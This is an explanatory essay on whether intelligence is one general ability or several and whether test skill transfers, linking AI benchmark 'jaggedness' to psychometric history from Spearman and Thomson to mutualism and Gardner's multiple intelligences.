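# Is Intelligence One Thing or Several, and Does Skill on Tests Carry Over to the Real World?

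## What is being asked when people call an AI system book-smart?

A book-smart person does well in exams but copes badly with everyday life. Critics say that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, similarly earn high marks on tests but make odd mistakes elsewhere. This criticism raises two questions that psychologists have debated about people for more than a century: whether intelligence is one ability or several, and how far learning in one subject helps with anything else.

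In 2026 AI systems produced computer-checked proofs on two of the most famous open problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids and the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) contrasts this kind of work with the task of counting, in a picture of coffee mugs, how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong.

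The question about the mugs is one of 544 simple questions, grouped into 136 families of four near-copies. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship and the best of the 18 models in the study, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly when asked once. When each question was asked four times, it got all sixteen answers right in 92.4% of the families, compared with 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Models with those scores are still capable. Individual human testers scored 90.8% on the first question of each family, which is lower than the best models. The question-writers also kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the set overstates how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. Each model answered alone, in one attempt and without tools, unlike in the setup that produced the proofs. Oddly, the models did badly at counting objects and reading text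 in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. They almost always got logical deduction right, although people did worst at it.

### Two questions in one phrase

"Book-smart" combines two claims, one about the structure of intelligence and one about transfer. The structural claim is that someone can have a lot of one ability and little of another. The transfer claim is that skill gained in one setting, such as exam practice, doesn't work in another.

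Structure concerns correlation, the degree to which two quantities rise and fall together across a group. Taller people tend to have bigger feet, so height and shoe size correlate. The usual measure runs from 1 (the two always rise together) through 0 (no such pattern) to −1 (one falls whenever the other rises). Across the task types in the coffee-mug study, human accuracy and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. Researchers also use correlations between test scores to derive the general factor, a single number for each person or system that accounts for much of why the scores rise and fall together.

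Transfer is a matter of cause. If somebody practises one thing and nothing else changes, does another thing improve?

Scores in two subjects can correlate even when skill in one doesn't carry over to the other, as an invented example shows. Three companies each train a model on medical questions and on programming. The smallest can afford 10 units of practice in each subject, the next 20 and the largest 30, and a model's score in a subject equals its units of practice. The models therefore score 10 and 10, 20 and 20, and 30 and 30. The correlation is perfect, and a statistician would find a strong general factor. A fourth company then gives its model 30 units of programming and no medicine, and that model scores 30 in programming and 0 in medicine. Skill never carried over between subjects. The first three models' scores correlated only because companies with larger budgets gave their models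 more practice in both.

Training can also carry over from one skill to another without making scores on the two correlate. Suppose every child in a town takes the same chess lessons, and the lessons make each child five points better at draughts. If the remaining differences between the children have unrelated causes in the two games, their chess and draughts scores will not correlate. So we can't tell from a table of scores alone, however long, whether training carries over, and someone has to train one skill and measure another to find out.

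### How developers build a language model

What a good exam result means for a model depends a good deal on what the model practised, and the practice comes in stages.

The first and broadest stage of training is text prediction. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of writing.

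A model can learn more than phrasing by predicting text. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) uses a sliding puzzle, in which the player puts 15 numbered tiles in order, to explain why. Bhatia wrote each solved puzzle as a sentence, using sixteen symbols for the starting board, one symbol for each tile moved, and a full stop at the end. A model that predicts the next symbol is choosing the next move. Similarly, to predict the next line of a worked physics answer, a model must either understand some of the physics or remember that answer.

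After this stage, a model only continues documents. Given a question, it may well add five more, as if continuing a worksheet. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests paired with good replies, which is called instruction training.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that earn a reward become more likely. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. For code, the program runs it to test whether it works. The method depends on answers that a machine can check, which are common in mathematics and programming, but a machine can't check advice to a friend about a difficult landlord in the same way. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest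 that both instruction training and reinforcement learning may make a model's abilities more uneven, because they push it towards specific goals. They offer this as a possibility to investigate and have not measured it.

Finally, developers often use the finished model as an agent, a system that takes actions over many steps. They place it inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, the harness let models run code and inspect the images more closely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although the Claude model made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Such a score depends on both the model and the harness, so changing either one could change it.

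### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

A system's training distribution is the range of situations its training examples come from and how often each occurs. For example, watches in advertisements nearly always show 10:10, and image generators have learned from many advertisements. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 image generators by requesting pictures of three clocks. When the request named no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. When it called for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, the 20 most current systems got all three right in only 34% of their images. Adding a drawing of the correct dial to the request raised that to 75%.

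A situation outside the training distribution is called out-of-distribution. An icy hill is out-of-distribution for a driver who learned on dry roads in a flat town. The boundary is seldom sharp. For example, 2:35 presumably appeared in the training images, but rarely. Outsiders also have trouble locating the boundary because the leading companies do not publish their training data.

AI systems are especially prone to error on rare cases that resemble common ones. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) describes how Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that a car needed to go to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They recommended walking, probably because that is good advice for almost any other 50-metre errand. Kelly and colleagues found the same kind of error in about 8% of the wrong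 answers they classified. In these, the model solved the well-known version of a riddle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed.

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge and skills already learned, from fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about new problems. A cook making a familiar sauce relies on the first, and needs the second to cook in a stranger's kitchen with half the ingredients missing. The same question can call for either, depending on who is answering. An olympiad problem demands fluid reasoning from a pupil who has never seen a similar one, but little from a pupil who worked through the solution last week. A language model has taken in far more worked solutions than any pupil could, so a correct answer from it doesn't show which ability it used.

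The other half of the question is how far a skill carries over to other tasks. Near transfer is improvement on tasks much like those practised, as when someone who can drive a small car soon learns to drive a van. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that look quite different. An example would be if chess lessons raised a child's marks in mathematics.

Common sense gives a rough idea of which tasks count as near for people, but it is a poor guide for models. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users who get a correct answer to one request and a confident, wrong answer to another that looks much like it. The coffee-mug study measured this unevenness using families of four near-copies. Across the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions, while the model answered the other three correctly every time. In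 one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Chance slips account for some of this pattern, but they would not lead most of the models to fail the same question. The researchers had written the four variants to be equally hard, so something they had not noticed in that variant made it harder for the models.

### What a test score stands for

Nearly all the evidence on AI abilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare systems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself, so a model that does well on mathematics problems is said to have mathematical reasoning.

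Whether that step is sound depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The driving theory test has good construct validity for knowledge of the rules of the road and very little for parking. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. The paper distinguishes what a benchmark is meant to measure from the task used to measure it and from the scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a set of school word problems, and its scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer.

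The difference between a benchmark's task and the ability it is meant to measure can be easy to miss. The AIME, an American mathematics competition now popular as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. Bean and colleagues point out that a high AIME score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity.

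Weak tests make it harder to tell whether different abilities are linked and whether skill on tests carries over to other tasks. About a fifth of the reviewed benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can itself be hard for a model. Scores on two benchmarks that share such a requirement may correlate only because some models handle formats better, and a reader could mistake that for a link between, say, logic and medical knowledge. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) describes models as "essentially cramming for the exam" and concludes that rising scores mean only that they have got better at that exam's kind of question. This may be right for some benchmarks, but the rising scores are equally compatible with a broad improvement.

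The ability itself is also hard to define. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where specialists in AI testing walked to different parts of a room to show how far they agreed with provocative statements. They ended up scattered, with almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means in an AI system or whether the word refers to anything there at all.

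### Uneven profiles

Jaggedness is the current name for the uneven ability in the coffee mug example, in which a system is expert on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. The word goes back to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar.

People are also better at some things than others, so Morris and colleagues measure a model's jaggedness against the human profile. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. They also cap the result so that one vastly superhuman score doesn't dominate the index. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, scored 13.20 on the AIME against a human average of 6.24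 and a standard deviation of 3.5, or 1.99 standard deviations above the average contestant. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it was 1.02 standard deviations below the average person. The jaggedness index is the spread of a model's results around their own mean, which for Gemini was 1.50. A model with the same result on every task would have an index of zero, whether that result was above or below the human average.

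For the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, the two results were 2.29 and 0.47, and the index fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only to illustrate the method. Still, particular weaknesses can shrink quickly. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model score on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, rose from 13.3% in September 2025 to 66.7% a year later, compared with 89.1% for people.

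The Gemini figures also show why jaggedness does not settle whether intelligence is one thing or several. By human standards, both models were much stronger at mathematics than at visual puzzles, yet the newer model beat the older one at both. Jaggedness is unevenness among a single system's abilities, so every model in a group can be jagged even when scores on different tests are correlated across the group.

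## Do people's test scores point to one general ability or several?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is likely to be better than average at picturing how an object would look from behind. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Hundreds of studies have found it, and *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) calls it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. Psychologists still disagree about why it occurs.

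### Spearman's schoolchildren

Charles Spearman first found the pattern in English schools. His *General Intelligence* (1904) reported tests on children at a village school in Berkshire and on boys at an upper-class preparatory school. At the preparatory school, he played pairs of notes on a single-stringed instrument, and each boy wrote down which note was higher. He compared the results with the boys' class rankings in Classics, French, English, mathematics and music.

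Every correlation was positive. The highest was 0.83, between Classics and French, and the lowest was 0.40, between music and telling notes apart. Oddly, skill at telling notes apart correlated more strongly with Classics (0.66) than with music.

Spearman then corrected for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. For example, a child who sleeps badly before one test and guesses luckily on another gets two scores that match less well than the abilities behind them. Spearman divided the average correlation between two groups of measures by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. In the village school, ratings of intelligence correlated with tests of the senses at 0.38. The ratings correlated with each other at 0.55, and the sensory tests with each other at 0.25. The formula gives 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1. Spearman took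 this to mean that the intelligence ratings had the same thing in common as the sensory tests did.

He tried the formula on a case where he knew the correlation should be 1.00. A man and a woman each shot several times at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52 because both often missed, but the corrected figure was 1.00.

Spearman concluded that one common function accounts for all the correlations between subjects, except between very similar ones. Two Latin exercises, for instance, shared something with each other that they did not share with two French ones. This was a bold conclusion to draw from so little data. The main results at the preparatory school came from the 22 boys who took music lessons, and he relied on an estimate to correct for errors in the pitch test. Later research confirmed the positive correlations, but not the claim that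 a single function explains nearly all of them.

### Abilities that cluster

Test scores form clusters that a single general factor cannot account for. Vocabulary, for example, correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation, the ability to imagine objects turned around. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people have several primary mental abilities rather than one general ability, and he originally treated them as unrelated.

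Invented scores on four tests show how a general factor and separate abilities can appear in the same data. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much people's scores differ. If each test is scaled to have a variance of 1, the four tests have a total variance of 4. A principal component is a weighted sum of the four scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first component is the weighted sum with the largest possible variance.

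Suppose every pair of the four tests correlates at 0.5. Because the correlations are all equal, the first component gives each test the same weight, ½. The unweighted sum of the four scores has a variance of 4 from the tests themselves, plus twice the correlation of each of the six pairs, for a total of 10 (4 + 2 × 6 × 0.5). Weighting each score by ½ divides that variance by four. The first component accounts for 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5%, and the other three account for 0.5 each.

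Now suppose that two of the tests are verbal and two are spatial. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.7, and tests of different kinds at 0.3. The sum of the four scores has a variance of 4 + 2 × (2 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3) = 9.2, so the first component accounts for 9.2 / 4 = 2.3 units of variance. The second subtracts the spatial scores from the verbal ones and accounts for 1.1 units. The last two compare the tests within each pair and account for 0.3 units each.

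| Component | Every correlation 0.5 | 0.7 within pairs, 0.3 across |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all four tests | 2.5 (62.5%) | 2.3 (57.5%) |
| Verbal pair minus spatial pair | 0.5 (12.5%) | 1.1 (27.5%) |
| One verbal test minus the other | 0.5 (12.5%) | 0.3 (7.5%) |
| One spatial test minus the other | 0.5 (12.5%) | 0.3 (7.5%) |

The first component accounted for 57.5% of the variance in the four tests, but more than a quarter of the variance separates people who are better with words from people who are better with shapes. A large first component therefore doesn't rule out distinct groups of abilities.

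Thurstone's original theory requires tests of different kinds to be uncorrelated. With two tests of each of two kinds, correlations of 0.7 within each kind and zero between kinds would produce two components tied at 1.7 units of variance each, and no general factor. In real scores, Thurstone's abilities correlate with one another, so psychologists brought back a general factor to describe those correlations.

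*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first principal component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in real sets of tests. It also finds a general factor in the benchmark scores of AI models. Factor analysis tends to give lower figures than principal component analysis because it sets aside the part of each score that no other test shares. For the four tests that all correlate at 0.5, it attributes 50% of the variance to the general factor instead of 62.5%. With either method, the percentage describes differences between people, so a figure of 50% does not mean that half of anyone's thinking depends on a general ability.

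### From two kinds of intelligence to three levels

Raymond Cattell, a pupil of Spearman's, divided intelligence into fluid and crystallised intelligence. Scores on tests of fluid intelligence peak in early adulthood, while scores on tests of crystallised intelligence tend to keep improving. Cattell's model, which John Horn developed further, also included visual-spatial ability, speed and retrieval from memory. The original model had no general factor.

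In a 1993 book surveying the factor-analytic studies, John Carroll arranged abilities in three levels, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as fluid and crystallised intelligence in the middle, and the general factor at the top. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory merges this hierarchy with Cattell's model and keeps the general factor. Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg objected that such schemes leave out other kinds of intelligence, including practical intelligence.

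Including a general factor above the broad abilities is partly a choice of description. Kovacs and Conway point out that a model in which the broad abilities correlate, with nothing above them, can usually describe the same scores. A general factor summarises those correlations in one number, but doesn't by itself explain what produces them.

The general factor is almost indistinguishable from fluid reasoning in many studies. Kovacs and Conway discuss a review of 14 such studies, in which the two correlated at 0.93 or more. Most of the studies were too small to detect a modest difference, so the two may not be exactly the same. School learning is also closely related to the general factor, but not identical to it. Kaufman and colleagues (2012) derived one general factor from cognitive tests and another from tests of school achievement, and found an average correlation of 0.83 between them.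 The correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 and generally rose with age.

### The same factor from different tests

If the general factor reflected only the test writers' preferences, different sets of tests should produce different general factors. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Just one g* with 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their relatives and spouses. During a week of assessments, the participants took 42 tests from three batteries designed by separate teams. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another patterns and non-verbal reasoning, and the third was the Wechsler scale, a widely used intelligence test.

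Researchers computed a general factor for each of three test batteries. The factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00, so people would rank in almost the same order on any of them. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the finding using five batteries.

Individual tests correlated with the general factor to very different degrees. The correlation was 0.85 for a test of working out family relationships and 0.81 or 0.82 for the three vocabulary tests. It was only 0.67 for Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles that many people regard as the purest measure of general intelligence, although the researchers used a modified version. The lowest correlation was 0.31, for a test of tracing a path through a grid of dots.

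Johnson and colleagues estimate that the general factor accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. They warn against treating the rest as noise, because specific strengths in one test battery also showed up in the others. Their results support a hierarchy like Carroll's, with a stable general factor and real abilities below it, but don't show that a single ability causes the correlations between test scores.

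### What makes the scores correlate?

When all the correlations between tests are positive, factor analysis can always extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test. This follows from algebra, so finding such a factor adds no evidence beyond the positive correlations themselves. The same procedure works for athletics. *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (dynomight, 2021) reports no negative correlations among the results of physical tests, such as pull-ups and hand grip, for 283 male students in Michigan. We can give each student an overall fitness score without supposing that a single organ produces all of their fitness.

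The simplest explanation is still a common cause. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, a leading later defender of the general factor, proposed the speed of mental operations, and Hans Eysenck proposed the efficiency with which nerves transmit signals. The common cause could have many causes of its own. Tailcalled, a commenter on dynomight's essay, compares the common cause to temperature. Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all warm an object, but the object still has one temperature, which affects all of it. Similarly, hundreds of genes might influence intelligence through one property of the brain.

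#### Sampling

Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation that involves no common cause. Suppose the mind has 100 small elements that vary from person to person, and someone who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Each test draws on 50 elements, chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 50.

Each element has a one-in-two chance of being in the first test and the same chance of being in the second, so on average two tests share a quarter of the elements, or 25. If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 50, of which 25 comes from shared elements. The expected correlation is 25/50, or 0.5. Four such tests give the first matrix again, with a first component that accounts for 62.5% of the variance, although the model contains no general ability.

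*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) shows that the expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of the fractions of the elements they draw on, whether or not those fractions are one half. A test that draws on 80% of the elements and one that draws on 20% would correlate at √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4. Tests that draw on more of the elements would therefore correlate more strongly with other tests, as tests with a large share of the general factor do.

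Sampling also reproduces the agreement between batteries that Johnson and colleagues found. If two batteries draw on the same 100 elements, a test in one correlates at 0.5 with a test in the other, just as it does with other tests in its own battery. Spearman's formula then gives a correlation of 0.5/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 1 between the two general factors, so they would be identical even though no single ability produced them.

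Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, first made the argument with dice. He designed ten imaginary tests whose scores depended on 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test each, and none of the others counted towards more than five. He and his students threw all the dice 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys. The correlations between the tests still passed the mathematical check that Spearman used to detect a general factor. Thomson wrote that the mathematics left the existence of general ability "an entirely open question".

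Tredoux objects to Thomson's later version of the theory, in which tests sample the elements at random. Tredoux argues that an element that can help with any test is a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has divided general intelligence into pieces rather than removed it. This is fair as a point about the word "general", but the pieces are independent, so there need be no single property of the brain to find. The objection is also weaker against Thomson's 1916 dice experiment, where no die affected more than half of the tests. However, Thomson had carefully designed the overlaps in that experiment, and nothing in it suggested that real minds have the same pattern.

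#### Mutualism

Abilities may also start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others grow. A child with a better memory may find it easier to develop strategies for solving problems, and good strategies help the child make better use of memory. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed this account, called mutualism, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another.

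In their model, each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off. Without help it would stop at its own limit, which might depend on the size or speed of some part of the brain. The other abilities raise it above that limit. Its final level is

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where xᵢ is the level of one ability, Kᵢ is its own limit, and Mᵢⱼ is how much help it gets from each other ability xⱼ. In the main simulation there were 16 abilities, with limits that averaged 3, and every M was 0.05. An average person's abilities therefore settle at 12, because 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12.

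If a person's limit for memory is one unit higher, their memory ends up about 1.14 units higher and each of the other 15 abilities about 0.19 units higher. Scores become correlated because a higher limit for any one ability raises all the others too. In a simulation of 1,000 people whose limits were independent of one another, the final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor described them well. The correlations disappeared when the abilities did not help one another.

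Two simulated people can have the same high general score, one because of an exceptionally high limit for memory and the other because of a high limit for language. When the researchers made abilities strengthen others in their own group more (0.08) than those in other groups (0.02), the scores formed four groups with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy.

#### Process overlap

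Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway introduced in 2016, is closer to Thomson's idea but doesn't rely on random sampling. According to the theory, many kinds of test require executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, and each test also requires more specialised processes. A word puzzle and a rotation puzzle share executive demands, so their scores correlate, while two word puzzles also share verbal processes. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain that this overlap accounts for both the positive correlations and the clusters.

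Much of the support for the theory comes from research on working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. In the harder kind of test, people read sentences aloud and must remember the last word of each. In the simpler kind, they repeat a list of words or digits. Scores on the harder tests depend much less on whether the material is verbal or spatial. Kovacs and Conway describe a study in which about two thirds of what the harder tests had in common was shared between verbal and spatial versions. They infer that controlling attention, and not storage alone, links tests with different content.

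But there is probably no single executive ability either. Scores on different executive tests correlate only weakly, so Kovacs and Conway propose several separate processes that many tests require. They later argue that IQ is an index of specific abilities, not a measure of one underlying ability (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). On this view, IQ summarises those abilities without causing them, much as a price index summarises prices.

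### Evidence that could separate the explanations

More correlations from ordinary tests will not show whether the scores have a common cause. As Kovacs and Conway note, mathematicians have shown that no statistical test can distinguish Thomson's sampling model from a common cause. The same is true of mutualism if all the abilities help one another equally, because it then predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor that affects every test equally. Other versions of mutualism, such as one in which the abilities help each other in a circle, do not match any factor model.

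One possible experiment would use tests that each measured a single process. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that under the sampling theory such tests would not correlate, because they would have no processes in common. A common cause, such as faster nerves, would still make them correlate. But nobody seems able to build such tests. Even a simple reaction-time test requires people to see a signal, remember the instructions and press a button.

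Some patients with brain damage lose spatial abilities but keep verbal ones, and others show the reverse. Damage can also impair fluid abilities and spare crystallised ones, or the reverse. If people used one general ability to solve both word problems and spatial problems, damage to that ability should make them worse at both. Kovacs and Conway regard this pattern as strong evidence against such an ability, and the pattern is hard to explain if one exists.

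Test scores could still have a common cause of another kind. Jensen thought of the general factor as something that affects how well all mental processes work, not as a process that people use. Low voltage similarly dims every lamp in a house, although breaking one lamp leaves the others lit. Evidence from patients with local brain damage therefore counts against a general faculty but is much less informative about a property of the whole brain.

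Researchers have looked for such a property, but so far none they have measured in the brain explains enough of the general factor to be its single common cause. The condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, is one of the more promising candidates, but it accounts for only about 10% of the variance in the general factor. Mental speed also explains only part of it. Researchers might still find a single cause, or several modest causes might add up to something like tailcalled's temperature.

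Test scores have risen unevenly across generations. Average scores on Raven's matrices have risen by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic scores rose by only two or three points in half a century. A rise in one general ability should have improved all of these. Some defenders of the general factor reply that the gains were in specific abilities. This is possible, because the causes of differences between generations may differ from the causes of differences among people of the same age. But the uneven gains do show that fluid reasoning can improve a great deal without a similar improvement in vocabulary, even though people who do better on one tend to do better on the other within a generation.

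Thomson's theory also has difficulties. Jensen and Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests are strongly related to the general factor, although under his theory narrow tests should draw on few elements. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards also correlate only modestly, even though the tasks look nearly the same. Process overlap theory explains the digit results better. Repeating a list forwards mostly requires storage, while reversing it also requires control of attention, and backward recall is more closely related to the general factor.

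Mutualism's predictions about growth distinguish it more clearly from the other explanations. In the model, final abilities do not depend on their starting levels. This fits an old finding that test performance in the first three years of life barely predicts performance at 18, although tests for babies necessarily use very different tasks.

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a more direct test, using data on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicted this two-way pattern and fitted the data better than either a general factor or Cattell's theory that people invest fluid intelligence in acquiring crystallised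 knowledge.

This is the best evidence here for any one of the explanations, but it covers only two abilities on two occasions. Perhaps teenagers with large vocabularies get better teaching, which then improves their reasoning. An experiment could rule that out by teaching vocabulary to a randomly chosen group and measuring whether their reasoning later grew faster than other people's. If mutualism is right, it should, since in that theory abilities are correlated only because progress in one carries over to another.

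## Are practical, social and emotional intelligence separate abilities?

Most of the tests behind the general factor use words, numbers and shapes. Hardly any measure how well people calm an angry customer, learn a dance or work out what a difficult boss wants. The positive correlations might therefore hold only for school-like tasks, and the abilities people use in the rest of life might be separate.

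Three kinds of evidence would help show that an ability is separate. The first is a low correlation with other abilities. The second is that scores on it improve predictions of something that matters, such as performance at work, even when people's other abilities are already known. The third is dissociation, in which some people lack the ability but keep the others, and other people show the reverse.

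A low correlation with other mental tests is not enough to show that a test measures a separate intelligence. Scores from coin tosses would correlate with nothing, so a low correlation means little unless the scores also predict something. Even both together are not enough, since height correlates weakly with vocabulary and predicts success at basketball, but nobody calls it a kind of intelligence. Psychologists count the broad abilities in CHC theory as distinct even though they correlate with one another. A separate type of intelligence would have to be much more independent than those abilities are.

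### Gardner's eight intelligences

In 1983 the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner proposed seven relatively independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic (skill in using one's body), interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added naturalist intelligence, the ability to distinguish kinds of plants, animals and weather. *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences* (2011), a chapter by Davis, Christodoulou, Seider and Gardner, stresses that everyone has all eight, but that their relative strengths differ from person to person.

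To qualify, an ability must first help people to solve problems that matter in at least some cultures. Gardner (2011), in *Frames of Mind*, a later edition of the 1983 book, then looks for eight signs:

- Brain damage can destroy the ability, or spare it, in isolation.
- Some savants, prodigies or other exceptional people have it to a degree far out of line with their other abilities.
- It has identifiable core operations, such as handling pitch and rhythm in music.
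- It develops along its own path towards expert performance.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
- Experiments on how people perform tasks support it.
- So do results from mental tests.
- People can express it in a system of symbols, such as words or numbers.

An ability doesn't need to meet all eight of Gardner's criteria to count as an intelligence. Gardner publishes his grounds for each choice so that others can check them, but he admits that the choice is "reminiscent more of an artistic judgment than of a scientific assessment". For example, he accepts that face recognition seems fairly independent, has its own area of the brain and develops in its own way, but he leaves it out because cultures do not seem to value it highly. White (2008), in *Illusory Intelligences?*, replies that social life would hardly be possible without face recognition.

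Gardner gives the most weight to evidence from brain damage, followed by evidence from exceptional individuals. White, a philosopher of education, describes two people with low general ability: an 11-year-old boy who could draw complicated buildings perfectly just after seeing them, and a man who could play piano pieces after hearing them three times. White doubts that such feats are intelligent, because they seem mechanical and lack the flexible choice of means to an end.

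Whatever we call these skills, the cases show that someone can draw or play extraordinarily well without high general ability, but not how the abilities are related in most people. Similarly, a few people have one leg much stronger than the other, yet the strength of people's left and right legs is closely correlated.

### Testing the eight together

*Beyond g*, a 2006 paper by Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon, tested the theory on 200 people. Each participant took two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate test of general cognitive ability. For most of the intelligences, at least one of the two tests was non-verbal.

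If Gardner's eight intelligences were independent, scores on tests of different intelligences should have been roughly uncorrelated. Instead, the scores were positively correlated, and factor analysis produced a large general factor. A test of mathematical reasoning and a classification task from the naturalist domain correlated most strongly with that factor. The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea of naturalist intelligence, which Gardner had added as a distinct ability.

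All the purely cognitive tests correlated with the separate measure of general ability, but the musical tests, the bodily-kinaesthetic tests and one of the two intrapersonal tests did not. In a sample of 200, a correlation of about 0.14 is statistically significant, so some of the cognitive tests may have been only weakly related to general ability. The musical result differs from Spearman's finding that boys who were good at telling notes apart tended to do well in Classics.

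Gardner objected that the tests all relied on linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence, even those meant to measure other intelligences. Visser and colleagues replied that correlations depend on whether the same people do well on different tasks, not on whether the tasks use language (recounted in Waterhouse, 2023, *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*). This reply isn't fully convincing, because if every test required careful reading, good readers would do well on all of them and the scores would correlate for that reason alone. The non-verbal tests reduce this problem but do not remove it.

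A better reply comes from studies that used Gardner's own kind of test. In the 1980s he and his colleagues developed activities for preschool children to assess each intelligence in its natural setting, for example bodily skill through movement. Castejón and colleagues analysed activities of this kind in 2010. No model fitted perfectly, but in the best one the intelligences were correlated and still partly distinct. This is closer to the hierarchy of broad abilities under a general factor than to eight independent intelligences.

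In 2010, Almeida and colleagues gave 294 children a set of Gardner's tasks and a conventional aptitude battery. They found one factor for Gardner's tasks and another for the conventional tests, with no general factor across the two. Waterhouse points out that a single factor for Gardner's tasks is evidence against independent intelligences. But the lack of a common factor also fits poorly with a single general ability, and it contrasts with the near-perfect agreement between batteries that Johnson and colleagues found in adults. Gardner's tasks may have formed their own factor because children who enjoyed the hands-on format did well on all of them.

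### Can the theory fail a test?

Gardner and a co-author wrote in 1993 that significant correlations between the intelligences, on appropriate tests, would invalidate their supposed independence, which gave a clear way to refute the theory. In *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, Gardner and Moran (2006) are less willing to treat correlations as a refutation. They suggest that correlations might reflect how the intelligences interact. They also describe a "searchlight" profile, with several intelligences of similar strength, and a "laser" profile, with one or two that overshadow the rest.

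The suggestion doesn't explain a positive manifold, which depends on differences between people and not on how even each person's profile is. If everyone had a searchlight profile, scores would correlate only if some people were stronger across all the abilities than others, and that difference would itself be a general factor. Laser profiles would tend to lower the correlations, because people who were strong in one ability would be weaker in most others.

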